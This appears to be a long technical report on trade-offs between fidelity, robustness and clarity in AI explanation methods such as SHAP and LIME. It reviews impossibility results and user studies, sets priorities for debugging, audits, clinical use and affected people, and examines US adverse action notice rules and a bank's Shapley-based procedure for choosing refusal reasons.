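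They illustrate the problem with an automated check on profile pictures. The check computes the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background, and rejects the picture if the result is too low. If the two are equally bright, making the background either lighter or darker would increase the difference, but the gradient is zero. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods all gave flat maps, and changing the picture as the maps indicated would not have increased the contrast.

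Fokkema and colleagues find it unsatisfactory to accept discontinuities at a few exceptional inputs, because many people may have inputs near such a point and know someone similar who received very different advice. Giving all the directions that work, such as "make the background lighter or darker", is more promising, because the set of directions can change gradually even where the best single direction changes abruptly.

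The theorem is about recourse, which is different from fidelity to the slope. An explanation that reports the exact slope of x², which is 2x, is correct and continuous everywhere, but at zero the slope is zero, so it gives the user no direction to move in.

### Equally good models that rank features differently

Stability can also concern what happens when a bank retrains its model, which is the subject of Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers. They consider rankings of features by overall importance in a model, and define three requirements:

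- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is larger.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it contains no ties.

One proof shows that no feature ranking can meet all three requirements if the training procedure has the Rashomon property. A procedure has this property if, for any two features in a correlated group, it can produce one model in which the first feature is more important and another in which the second is.

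Suppose two credit bureaus supply nearly identical debt scores. Model A multiplies the first bureau's score by 0.3 and the second's by 0.1, and model B swaps those weights. The two models give nearly the same predictions, but a faithful ranking puts the first bureau's score on top for model A and the second's on top for model B, so one ranking can't be faithful to both. Caraker and colleagues checked the logic of their proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but that check doesn't show that the proof's assumptions hold for a given model.

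Correlation alone doesn't guarantee the Rashomon property. If one of two correlated features predicts defaults much better than the other, every good model may rank them in the same order. Caraker and colleagues derive the property for features that are interchangeable in the data, with a training procedure that has no built-in preference for either. But they also report that rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* describes several models with low error whose SHAP explanations ranked the features differently.

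Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging their SHAP values, and reporting interchangeable features as tied. They say this brings the rate of ranking flips below 1%. In the example, the average weight is 0.2 for both bureaus. They describe reporting a tie as giving up completeness, but by their own definition the tie is also unfaithful to model A, which relies more on the first bureau. The average describes what this training procedure tends to produce. A bank that used model A to refuse an applicant can still explain model A faithfully, as long as it accepts that the explanation may change after retraining.

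### Models whose output jumps

Sengupta and colleagues, who proposed the reliability index, also prove an impossibility result for models whose output jumps. Here the model is fixed again, and stability means that the explanation changes little when the input does. They call an explanation locally faithful if, for inputs near x,

distance between the explanations ≥ c × difference between the outputs

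for some fixed c above zero. Suppose a decision tree gives a refusal score of 0.80 to applicants with incomes below 30,000 and 0.30 to everyone else. Two applicants on either side of the cut-off have outputs that differ by 0.50, however close their incomes are. Their explanations must therefore differ by at least 0.50c, so they can't converge as the incomes do.

This proof depends mostly on its definition of local faithfulness, which is questionable. The exact gradient of a linear model does not meet this definition, because the gradient stays the same while the output changes. For some methods, such as SHAP, the conclusion holds without the definition. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and an average score. If the score jumps by 0.50, so does their sum, and with four features at least one value must change by 0.125 or more.

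Sengupta and colleagues suggest smoothing the model, or measuring stability only away from the jumps. They don't claim that reliable explanations are impossible in general.

An unsteady explanation may also be the correct one. The applicant with an income of 29,900 got the higher refusal score because of income, while the applicant with 30,100 was just above the cut-off. If the explanation gave both applicants the same moderate attribution for income, it would hide the cut-off from the people it affects most. Yeh and colleagues note that an explanation may be sensitive because the model is, and that making it less sensitive could then reduce its fidelity.

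Instability can also come from the explanation method. LIME, for example, uses random samples, so it can give different results for the same input. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its infidelity must be high for some input nearby. A developer can therefore make the same alterations to two inputs and check whether the model's responses differ as much as the explanations do. If the explanations differ a lot but the responses hardly differ, the method is probably at fault.

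### When steadier explanations are also more faithful

Smoothing can improve robustness and fidelity together. Yeh and colleagues applied SmoothGrad's averaging to several explanation methods and measured max-sensitivity and infidelity on 50 images from each of three datasets. The results for gradients multiplied by pixel values were:

| Images | Max-sensitivity, before and after smoothing | Infidelity, before and after smoothing |
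|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.56, 0.28 | 2.38, 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |

Lower is better on both metrics. Smoothing usually improved both, and in a few cases left one of them unchanged.

They explain the effect with a function of two features, a and b, that rises in small steps, first with one feature and then with the other. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the function equals 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b is irrelevant. When b increases to 12.1, the gradient becomes (0, 1). Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5) everywhere. If b rises from 11.9 to 15.9, the function rises from 16 to 18. The averaged gradient predicts this increase correctly, while the original gradient predicts no change.

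Yeh and colleagues also prove a bound on infidelity after smoothing:

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity nearby

C₁ is small if the model's responses vary much less between nearby inputs than the explanation's predictions do. C₂ is small if the explanation's errors at nearby inputs have opposite signs and cancel out. When both are small enough to make the fraction less than 1, smoothing brings infidelity below the average for nearby inputs.

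This is compatible with the |x| example, because fidelity there meant matching the slope at a single point, while infidelity can involve much larger changes. At x = 0.1, the best attribution depends on the size of the alterations:

| Attribution at x = 0.1 | Infidelity, alterations of ±0.05 | Infidelity, alterations of ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the exact slope) | 0 | 1.62 |
| 1/3 | 0.0011 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.0020 | 0.81 |

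The steadier attributions are less faithful for changes of 0.05 but more faithful for changes of 1, which cross the bend. A developer who reports a conflict between fidelity and robustness should therefore say how large a change the explanation is meant to describe.

Yeh and colleagues conclude that fidelity and sensitivity need not be in conflict. This holds when an explanation can still improve on both, as noisy gradients often can. Once improving one property means worsening the other, further smoothing to reduce sensitivity also reduces fidelity.

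### Changing the model

If the conflict comes from bends in the model, a developer can train a model with fewer of them. Yeh and colleagues did this with adversarial training, which teaches a network to give correct answers even on images altered to fool it. They prove an upper bound on the adversarial training loss that includes the size of the gradient and how fast the gradient changes, which suggests that the training discourages both. On handwritten digits, the max-sensitivity of gradient explanations fell from 2.32 to 0.21, and their infidelity fell from 2.42 to 0.36. Infidelity may have fallen partly because the new network's score changes less when an image is altered, which would also tend to make the errors in predicting those changes smaller.

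In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model already has robust explanations. For other models, they prove that combining the model with a kernel, a function that can be used to average over nearby inputs, gives strictly more robust explanations. These explanations are less faithful to the original model because they describe the smoothed model, while the original still makes the decisions.

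Explanations are also more informative when their steadiness comes from the model than when it is added afterwards. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a gradient explanation is informative if the gradient is known to change little within some distance of the input. The slope at one point is a guide to the model's output further away only if the slopes there are similar. For example, someone who knew only that |x| has a slope of +1 at 0.1 might predict a value of −0.1 at −0.1, where the true value is 0.1. Averaging the two slopes would make the attributions steadier, but the function would still bend at 0.

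A model that people can read directly eases the conflict further. Subhash and colleagues note that the explanation of such a model is the model itself, so it has perfect fidelity. A linear score with five features is also short and has the same slopes for every applicant. But a linear score with 100 features is still long, and a decision tree still jumps at its cut-offs. A description of the whole model doesn't change from one applicant to the next, though it may be too complex for applicants to understand.

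Even a short linear model can change when the bank retrains it. Lasso keeps linear models short by setting many coefficients to zero. It tends to keep only one feature from a correlated group, and Caraker and colleagues point out that this can be any feature in the group.

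## Which property should come first for which use?

When one explanation can't be faithful, robust and clear at once, a developer has to decide which property to protect. Most researchers who have written about this say the choice depends on what the explanation is for, but they disagree about which property should come first for each use.

*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020), a review, distinguishes three reasons for wanting an explanation. People may want to verify that a model has some other quality, such as fairness, or to discover something new, such as a drug target. For both of these, Markus and colleagues put fidelity first, because the reader needs to know how the model really works. People may also want to "manage social interaction", which includes doctors justifying their decisions to patients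 and companies meeting a legal duty to explain. Here they put interpretability first, because when people explain things to each other, they also tailor the explanation to their audience and don't necessarily give the most likely one.

They use "interpretability" to mean that an explanation is compact, which this report calls clarity, and that similar cases get similar explanations, which is closer to robustness. For social uses, they therefore advise accepting some loss of fidelity to get a shorter, more consistent explanation. If fidelity and interpretability are both very important, they recommend a model that people can read directly. They describe the scheme as a proposal that still needs evaluation.

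Markus and colleagues' argument about social uses is weak. The way people usually explain things doesn't show that it serves the listener well. A patient who agrees to a treatment, or a customer who contests a decision, relies on the explanation being true. Markus and colleagues themselves warn that someone who supplies an explanation may only want to win trust, while the recipient wants to know about the system's mistakes.

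*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), a checklist of properties for explanation methods, reports advice from Kulesza and colleagues to favour completeness over soundness. Soundness is how truthful an explanation is to the model, and completeness is how well it generalises beyond the case it was made for. Suppose one rule covers 2% of a bank's applicants and always matches the model's decision for them, while another covers 30% and matches it nine times out of ten. The advice favours the second rule, which is less sound but more complete. Soundness and completeness are both parts of fidelity, so the advice does not mean sacrificing fidelity for clarity. Kulesza and colleagues were studying explanations of music recommendations, where a wrong inference does the listener little harm. Sokol and Flach add, citing other work, that the preference is not universal and depends largely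 on the application.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, suggest that an engineer debugging a model may insist on faithful explanations, while a layperson using AI to support a decision may give up some faithfulness for compactness. They surveyed experts and crowd workers about which criteria matter most in different situations. Their list includes criteria that fidelity, robustness and clarity metrics don't measure, such as whether the explanation conveys how confident the model is. A person who relies on a model's advice needs this to know when to ignore it.

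A survey is a good way to find out what people want from an explanation, but it can't show which explanation leads them to better decisions. People may prefer short explanations and still make more mistakes with them.

### Clear but false explanations

A false explanation can be worse than none, because the reader often can't tell that it is false. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how this happens with heat maps. If a map highlights the object in a photograph, people conclude that the network relied on the object, because they would have done so themselves. They accept this explanation even if the network relied on something else.

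An explanation can easily miss what a model relied on. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers gave written reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Their model labelled over 97% of reviews correctly, which it could only do by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the model's attention weights, so an engineer who took those weights as an explanation would have found almost no sign that the model relied on them. An explanation that highlighted "wonderful" would have been wrong, even though it would have looked more convincing than a correct one that highlighted "the".

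The obvious reply is that a faithful explanation changes no decisions if nobody can read it. A simple calculation shows how much this reply concedes. Suppose readers act on an explanation whenever they understand it. Let r be the chance that they understand it, p the chance that it is right on the point they rely on, g the gain from acting on a correct explanation, and c the loss from acting on a wrong one:

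expected benefit = r × [p × g − (1 − p) × c]

With g = 1, three hypothetical explanations compare as follows:

| Explanation | Chance of being right, p | Chance of being understood, r | Benefit if c = 3 | Benefit if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Short | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.18 | −1.08 |
| Very short | 0.70 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −2.30 |

When errors do relatively little harm, the short explanation is slightly better than the detailed one, although it is wrong four times as often. When errors are serious, the short explanation does net harm, which grows as more people understand it. Making an explanation clearer strengthens its effect, but that effect is good only if p is above c/(g + c), which is 0.75 for c = 3 and about 0.91 for c = 10.

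This supports setting a minimum level of fidelity, based on how much harm an error would do, and then choosing the clearest explanation that meets it. The calculation assumes that readers can't detect a wrong explanation. If they can check it before acting, errors do less harm and the minimum can be lower.

### When fidelity to the model is not enough

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that researchers should first formally define the problem an explanation is meant to solve. They can then derive a correctness criterion from that definition and test methods on data where the right answer is known. They consider fidelity to the model insufficient for the purposes people usually have in mind, such as checking a model against expert knowledge, discovering something about the world, or finding out what to change.

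Their main evidence concerns *suppressor variables*, features that are unrelated to the outcome but help a model by removing noise from another feature. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, the model has to adjust for age to interpret the reading. Suppose the reading, measured from the normal value for a 40-year-old, is the disease signal plus 0.5 for each year over 40. A model can then recover the signal exactly:

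score = reading − 0.5 × (age − 40)

A 60-year-old with a reading of 10 gets a score of 10 − 10 = 0. The attributions are +10 for the reading and −10 for age when the baseline is a 40-year-old whose reading is 0. They describe the formula perfectly, but a doctor could easily conclude that age protects this patient, when age has nothing to do with the disease.

Haufe and colleagues say a method has the *statistical association property* if every feature it marks as important is statistically related to the outcome. They report that LIME, integrated gradients, common forms of SHAP and several other popular methods lack this property, as does pixel flipping, a test of fidelity. The doctor can therefore still make this mistake when an explanation has a good fidelity score. In the example, editing the patient's age changes the model's score, so a metric based on such edits favors an explanation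 that marks age as important.

A faithful explanation can't by itself support conclusions about the world, but fidelity can still be the right aim for someone whose question is about the model. An engineer who wants to know what happens when the age field is changed gets the right answer from the attribution of −10. But the engineer would be wrong to delete age from the model on the grounds that it is medically irrelevant, because without it the score would mix up illness and age. To avoid that mistake, the engineer needs to know how the features are related in the data as well as what the model does with them.

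### An experiment on properties and tasks

Most user studies compare popular methods, such as LIME and SHAP, so they don't show why one method worked better than another. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), Nofshin, Brown and colleagues instead built explanations with particular properties and tested which properties helped people with which task.

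They used four kinds of feature attribution. One was as faithful as possible. The others had to be sparse (few non-zero values), robust, or both, and were made as faithful as those requirements allowed. In one of their examples, robustness made the explanation less faithful. The faithful explanation of an input gave the first feature a value of 0, but the robust explanation gave it −0.85, the same value as for another input where the feature did matter.

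The participants did one of three tasks:

- For *forbidden features*, they decided whether a decision had relied on a trait that it was not allowed to use.
- For *counterfactual simulation*, they decided whether a risk score would go up or down after one measurement changed.
- For *forward simulation*, they predicted the model's output, either with or without time pressure.

Nofshin and colleagues first ran the tasks on simulated users, small decision trees trained on ten examples. Under time pressure, these users considered only the two features with the largest attributions. The simulations predicted 17 differences between kinds of explanation.

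The researchers then recruited 287 people online, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. This left a median of 10 people for each combination of task and explanation. To keep prior knowledge from affecting the results, the tasks were about the health of imaginary aliens, and the explanations appeared as advice from an alien researcher. Each participant saw 10 practice cases with the correct answers and then answered 30 test questions.

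| Task | Predicted best explanation | All participants | Better half of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden features | Faithful | Faithful beat all three others | Faithful beat all three others |
| Counterfactual simulation | Robust | Robust beat sparse | Robust beat all three others |
| Forward simulation, no time pressure | Faithful or sparse | Faithful beat sparse and robust combined | Faithful also beat robust |
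| Forward simulation, time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences | Sparse beat faithful |

Seven of the 17 predicted differences were significant among all participants, and 13 among the better half. None went significantly in the opposite direction.

The result for forbidden features is the most secure. The model's reliance on the forbidden trait was often small, with attributions around 0.05, and rounding such values down to zero hid what participants were looking for. The results for the better-scoring half of participants deserve less confidence. Nofshin and colleagues selected these people by the same scores they were comparing, which makes each group look more uniform, and the differences between groups more certain, than they are. The selection also leaves only about five people in a typical group.

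The study was designed to make differences visible. It used models in which the properties conflict, and many of the test questions were ones that simulated users had answered correctly only with the explanation predicted to be best. The results show that the right property can depend on the task, but not how much this matters for a real credit model or a real doctor.

### Why steady explanations helped with what-if questions

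The result for counterfactual simulation seems to count against putting fidelity first. The model in that task had a long-term trend with small waves on top. The function f(x) = x + 0.3 sin(10x), with the angle in radians, has the same kind of shape. At x = 0.3 its slope is −1.97, so an attribution equal to the slope predicts that raising x by 1 will lower the output by 1.97, but the output rises by 1.08. An attribution of 1 at every point, which ignores the waves, predicts a rise of 1.

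As in the |x| example, the steadier explanation is also more faithful for a change of that size. The experiment therefore supports measuring fidelity over changes as large as those the reader is asking about more than it supports abandoning fidelity.

However, some participants may have done well with robust explanations for another reason. Nofshin and colleagues read participants' written strategies and found that people given robust explanations in this task often ignored them and worked out the model's pattern from the practice cases. The researchers suggest that these explanations were easy to ignore because they never changed. If so, part of the advantage came from not distracting people, and it might disappear for a reader with no practice cases to learn from.

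The written strategies also give a little evidence on whether readers can detect bad explanations. Four participants doubted an explanation that lacked the property their task required. One noticed that it gave the forbidden trait a value of zero even when the correct answer was that the trait had been used. This participant could check the explanation against known answers, which someone who receives one explanation of one decision usually can't do.

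### Do metric scores predict usefulness?

If metric scores predicted how much an explanation helps people, a developer could skip most user studies. The available comparisons are discouraging.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested heat maps on people working with an AI to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs and distinguish dog breeds. Some of the images had been altered to fool the AI. The heat maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. On the harder dog task, people working with the AI and heat maps did worse than the AI alone. The heat maps' scores on automatic metrics correlated poorly with how well the human-AI teams performed.

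*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from psychophysical experiments, which measure people's responses under controlled conditions. The metrics computed without human participants did not allow a clear comparison of explanation methods or reflect what made an explanation useful to the participants.

A correlation may be poor because the metric is a bad measure of its property, because the property doesn't matter for the task, or because no explanation of this kind would help. A heat map can show exactly which parts of a dog's face the model relied on, but a person who doesn't know the breeds still can't judge whether the model got the right one. Nofshin and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks that people couldn't do well without information about the model. This may be why they found effects of fidelity, while Nguyen and colleagues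 found little benefit from heat maps.

A method's usefulness also depends on the situation. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested 1,150 participants to measure how much different attribution methods helped people understand an AI system in three real-world scenarios. The benefit of each method varied widely between scenarios. If one method is more useful for finding faults in a model and another for predicting its outputs, a metric that ignores the task can't rank the two correctly for both uses.

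Even a user study can test the wrong thing. Liao and colleagues point to earlier evidence that success at forward simulation, or predicting the model's output, is a limited predictor of success at real tasks. A doctor who already has the output on the screen needs to know whether to follow it, not how to predict it.

Good scores can still help a developer decide which explanations to test on people, and Nofshin and colleagues use their simulations this way. In medicine, research has often stopped before testing on people. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) reports on 102 works that applied or proposed explanation methods for medical images. To evaluate the explanations, 35% of these works used only computational metrics, 8% used a study of physicians, and 5% used both.

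### Priorities for four uses

The table gives a priority for each of four common uses. The property listed first must reach an adequate level before a developer compares explanations on any other property.

| Use | Reader | Claim the reader relies on | Costliest error | First property | Minimum for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Engineer | The model relied on these cues | Missing a cue that will fail in real use | Fidelity across all cues | Repeated runs give the same result; length matters little |
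| Compliance audit | Auditor | The model did not use a forbidden feature | Clearing a model that used it | Fidelity, including small effects | Repeated runs agree; no features left out for brevity |
| Clinical decision support | Doctor | This prediction rests on findings that matter for this patient | Following a wrong prediction | Fidelity for this patient | Readable in the time available; unaffected by noise in the scan |
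| Explanation to an affected person | Applicant or patient | Changing the named features would change the result | Spending effort on a change that doesn't work | Fidelity for changes the person can make | Short and in plain words; similar people get compatible advice |

Of these four priorities, only the one for audits has direct experimental support, from a small study of an artificial task. The others are judgements about which error does the most harm, and someone who weighs the harms differently could reasonably choose another order. Fidelity comes first in all four because each reader may act on the explanation, and acting on a wrong one could do considerable harm. For a music recommendation, clarity could reasonably come first. The four uses also rely on different claims, so they need different fidelity metrics, and an explanation that passes for one use may fail for another.

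#### Debugging

Engineers can tolerate long explanations with some false leads, because they can test each lead by changing the input and rerunning the model. They can't do this for a cue that the explanation omits. Subhash and colleagues make the same point about a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The scientist can use expert knowledge to discard false positives, but a false negative hides a possible discovery.

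Markus and colleagues describe a model of pneumonia patients that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Its developers could see and correct this serious fault because they had used a type of model that people can read directly. A short post-hoc explanation might have left asthma out for most patients, and the model could then have been put into use with the fault uncorrected.

A feature that looks irrelevant may be a suppressor variable that corrects another feature, as age does in the blood pressure example. The engineer should find out how the two features are related in the data before removing either.

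#### Compliance audit

Showing only the largest attributions is dangerous in an audit, because the auditor wants to establish that something is absent and small attributions that are left out will look absent. Nofshin and colleagues describe an employee who has to check whether a loan model used an attribute such as gender, and who may want every detail, however small.

But their definition of use is too narrow for a real audit. They count a feature as used if the model's output changes when the feature is removed. In the A, B, C example, removing A changes nothing because B has the same effect, yet A would raise the score if B were absent. A model could rely on gender in the same way if another feature duplicated it, so the auditor should remove features in combination as well as one at a time.

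The opposite mistake is also possible. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may give weight to a protected attribute only to remove related variation from other features. Whether this correction is allowed depends on the rule being enforced, which no metric can determine. A rule against including gender in the calculation would forbid it, while a rule against outcomes that depend on gender might not.

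An average fidelity score can also hide worse explanations for a minority of applicants. Subhash and colleagues treat equal explanation quality across groups as a separate property, called homogeneity. An auditor looking for discrimination should require it, because otherwise the check may be weakest for the people it is meant to protect.

#### Clinical decision support

The published advice for AI in medical imaging asks for several properties at once. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations, says developers should involve clinicians early in the design and use quantitative tests to make sure that explanations are trustworthy, consistent and robust. One metric it suggests is the area over the perturbation curve, which measures fidelity. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), which draws on earlier work including five criteria from Jin and colleagues, also asks whether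 clinicians find an explanation plausible, understandable and useful.

Plausibility is a risky criterion unless fidelity is established first. Haufe and colleagues describe the common expectation that radiologists will trust a cancer diagnosis more if told that it was based on tissue they also consider cancerous. A heat map that highlighted the most suspicious tissue in every scan, whatever the model relied on, would be very plausible, but it would increase trust in the model's wrong diagnoses as much as in its right ones.

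Clarity matters more for a doctor than for an engineer because the doctor has less time. Liao and colleagues cite research in which people making decisions under time pressure were less interested in explanations of the whole model and preferred less distracting information. In Nofshin and colleagues' experiment, sparse explanations also had an advantage under time pressure, but only among the better-performing half of participants. A hospital could reasonably choose the shortest explanation that meets its standard of fidelity.

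The hospital should then test whether doctors make better decisions with the explanation than without it. In the experiment with dog breeds, people with heat maps did worse than the AI alone, so the hospital can't assume they will. If a trial with doctors had a similar result, the hospital would do better to leave the explanation out, even if it scored well.

#### Explanation to an affected person

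People who receive a decision often want to know what they could do about it. Subhash and colleagues give as examples a refused loan applicant and a patient who wants to reduce cardiac risk. Both need a list of factors with no false positives, meaning the output should change if they act on the factors listed. The list should also be fairly short, because they may not have the time or inclination to read a complex one.

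An explanation can be faithful to the model and still useless to the reader. Sokol and Flach note that a bank's explanation is more helpful if it mentions the applicant's number of active loans rather than their age, because the applicant can pay off a loan. The evaluator should therefore test fidelity on changes of a kind and size that people can achieve.

The applicant wants a different output from the bank's model, so an accurate explanation of the model is enough to show which changes would work. The patient wants to be healthier, and a lower risk score doesn't help if the risk stays the same. Haufe and colleagues warn that treating a symptom can change a model's output without affecting the disease. Advice to a patient therefore needs medical evidence about causes, which even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model can't supply.

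People who act on a clear but wrong explanation can lose money or harm their health, so putting interpretability first for this use is reasonable only if the sole aim is to make them feel informed. Markus and colleagues would probably put it first because the use involves social interaction. Nofshin and colleagues class a refused applicant's question as counterfactual simulation, and in their experiment on that task, robust explanations worked better than sparse ones. They also suggest that refused applicants may prefer explanations that show only the most influential factors. A bank that wants to give applicants such a short list should test it by asking people which changes would alter the decision, then checking their answers against the model.

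## What would justify the choice when a loan is refused?

A US lender that refuses credit must state its "principal reasons" in an *adverse action notice*, and the law sets some requirements for those reasons. We can use these requirements to check whether the circumstances of a real decision can justify one test of fidelity over another. The duty to give reasons dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, which Regulation B implements. The duty also covers certain unfavourable changes to existing credit.

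### What the notice must say

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, gives its official interpretation of these rules in *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must give the actual reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

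These requirements demand fidelity, but the interpretation also allows for clarity. It sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

Sometimes the model's score is the wrong thing to explain. If a bank automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from the officer's review. In either case, an attribution could describe the model's score perfectly and still give a false explanation of the refusal.

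For refusals based on a score, the interpretation describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons, and it accepts other methods with substantially similar results. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. The average can come from applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or from all applicants. Suppose a scorecard has a pass mark of 90:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
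|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| Income | 15 | 30 | 32 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Total | 60 | 90 | 114 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is furthest behind on income (15 points) and length of residence (10 points). Compared with all applicants, the largest gaps are in payment record (25 points) and income (17 points). A notice listing two reasons would therefore depend on the method used, and the interpretation allows either method.

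Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score. This is true of a scorecard that adds up points, but not of a model in which one factor's effect depends on another.

### What the notice is for

Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes of the notice from the history of the legislation. One is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. A lender could defeat this purpose by giving a harmless reason for a refusal that was really based on a protected characteristic. The other is to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can correct an error in their records or improve their chances next time.

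A notice that serves one of these two purposes may fail the other, because they require fidelity to different claims, just as a compliance audit and an explanation to an affected person do.

### The rules after the changes of 2025 and 2026

In two circulars, from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB said that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to decisions by complex algorithms. Lenders often feed such algorithms large datasets, so they may refuse people for reasons that those people don't consider relevant to their finances, according to an archived CFPB press release (2025). Some lenders may still take the reasons they give from the checklist in a CFPB sample form. The agency said the law does not allow this if those reasons do not accurately explain the refusal.

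The CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. In April 2026 it issued a final rule that amended Regulation B itself. According to the US Government Accountability Office's review *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the amendments concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special purpose credit programs. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group.

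The rule removed disparate impact as a ground of liability under Regulation B, but as Shanklin and colleagues point out, it kept the notice requirement. It also kept the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, which is the kind of discrimination that notices mainly discourage. Lenders have therefore lost the CFPB's explicit guidance on algorithms, but they must still give accurate reasons.

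The amended rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others had challenged it in Washington in May, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and briefing runs until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second suit on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. In November the CFPB urged the Washington judge to uphold the rule, according to Perera (2026) in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*. Both suits concern the amended provisions, so neither is likely to change what a notice must say.

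### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues propose a way to find the reasons for a refusal when a model has interactions between its inputs. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure.

The model predicts the probability p that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses the application if p is above a cut-off. The calculation uses the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which rise and fall with p. The bank picks a reference profile that it would approve. It then divides the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference among the factors. In a model that simply adds up its factors, each factor's share is the difference in its own term. With an interaction between two factors, the share of the first is:

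share = ½ [f(a₁, a₂) − f(r₁, a₂)] + ½ [f(a₁, r₂) − f(r₁, r₂)]

Here f is the log-odds, a₁ and a₂ are the applicant's values, and r₁ and r₂ are the reference values. The formula averages the effect of switching the first factor when the second is at the applicant's value and when it is at the reference value. The result is a Shapley value with the reference profile as its baseline. The same method extends to any number of factors, though ten factors require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, runs of the model. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice.

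Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers, using ten predictors and a cut-off of 25%. One refused applicant had a predicted default risk of 85.8%. The largest shares for this applicant were:

| Predictor | Share of the difference |
|---|---|
| Accounts at least 30 days past due | 31.3% |
| Total amount past due | 28.9% |
| Age of oldest credit product | 26.5% |
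| Accounts at least 60 days past due | 16.6% |

If a notice gave two reasons, both would be about late payments. Nair and colleagues therefore combine closely correlated predictors and calculate one share for each group. Late payments then account for 75.7% and credit age for 30.2%, partly offset by a negative share for balances. Combining the predictors also avoids running the model on unrealistic profiles, such as one with several overdue accounts but no amount past due.

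Grouping makes the notice less repetitive but can make it less specific. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a group for revolving credit, such as credit cards. A large share for the group does not show whether the problem was high utilization (using much of the available credit), a high balance or a low limit. A bank also generally cannot get the group's share by adding up its members' shares. In the Wells Fargo example, the three measures of late payment have separate shares of 1.850, 1.712 and 0.984 in log-odds, a total of 4.546, but their share as a group is 4.476.

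### Choosing the reference applicant

Shanklin and colleagues use this procedure to show how a setting can justify a fidelity test, including the choice of comparisons, assessment rule and aggregation. They first show that the procedure already contains such a test, because choosing the factors with the largest shares gives the same result as ranking all notices of a fixed length by a variant of Bhatt and colleagues' correlation metric. A bank that scored its notices with this variant would always find that the procedure had chosen the best one. The score therefore can't justify the procedure, and the bank needs reasons from outside the calculation.

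Shanklin and colleagues consider three kinds of grounds. *Explanatory* grounds concern the form of the explanation and what it explains, *institutional* grounds concern the rules on what it must disclose, and *normative* grounds concern the purposes of disclosure. They find that all three favour a reference tied to the standard for approval:

- The notice explains why the bank refused an application instead of approving it, so the relevant comparison is with an application that it would approve.
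- One of the methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark.
- An applicant who wants to know where the application fell short learns more from someone who just qualified than from someone far above the line.

The institutional ground is the weakest of the three, because the official interpretation permits a reference near the approval line but does not require one. It also permits a comparison with all applicants.

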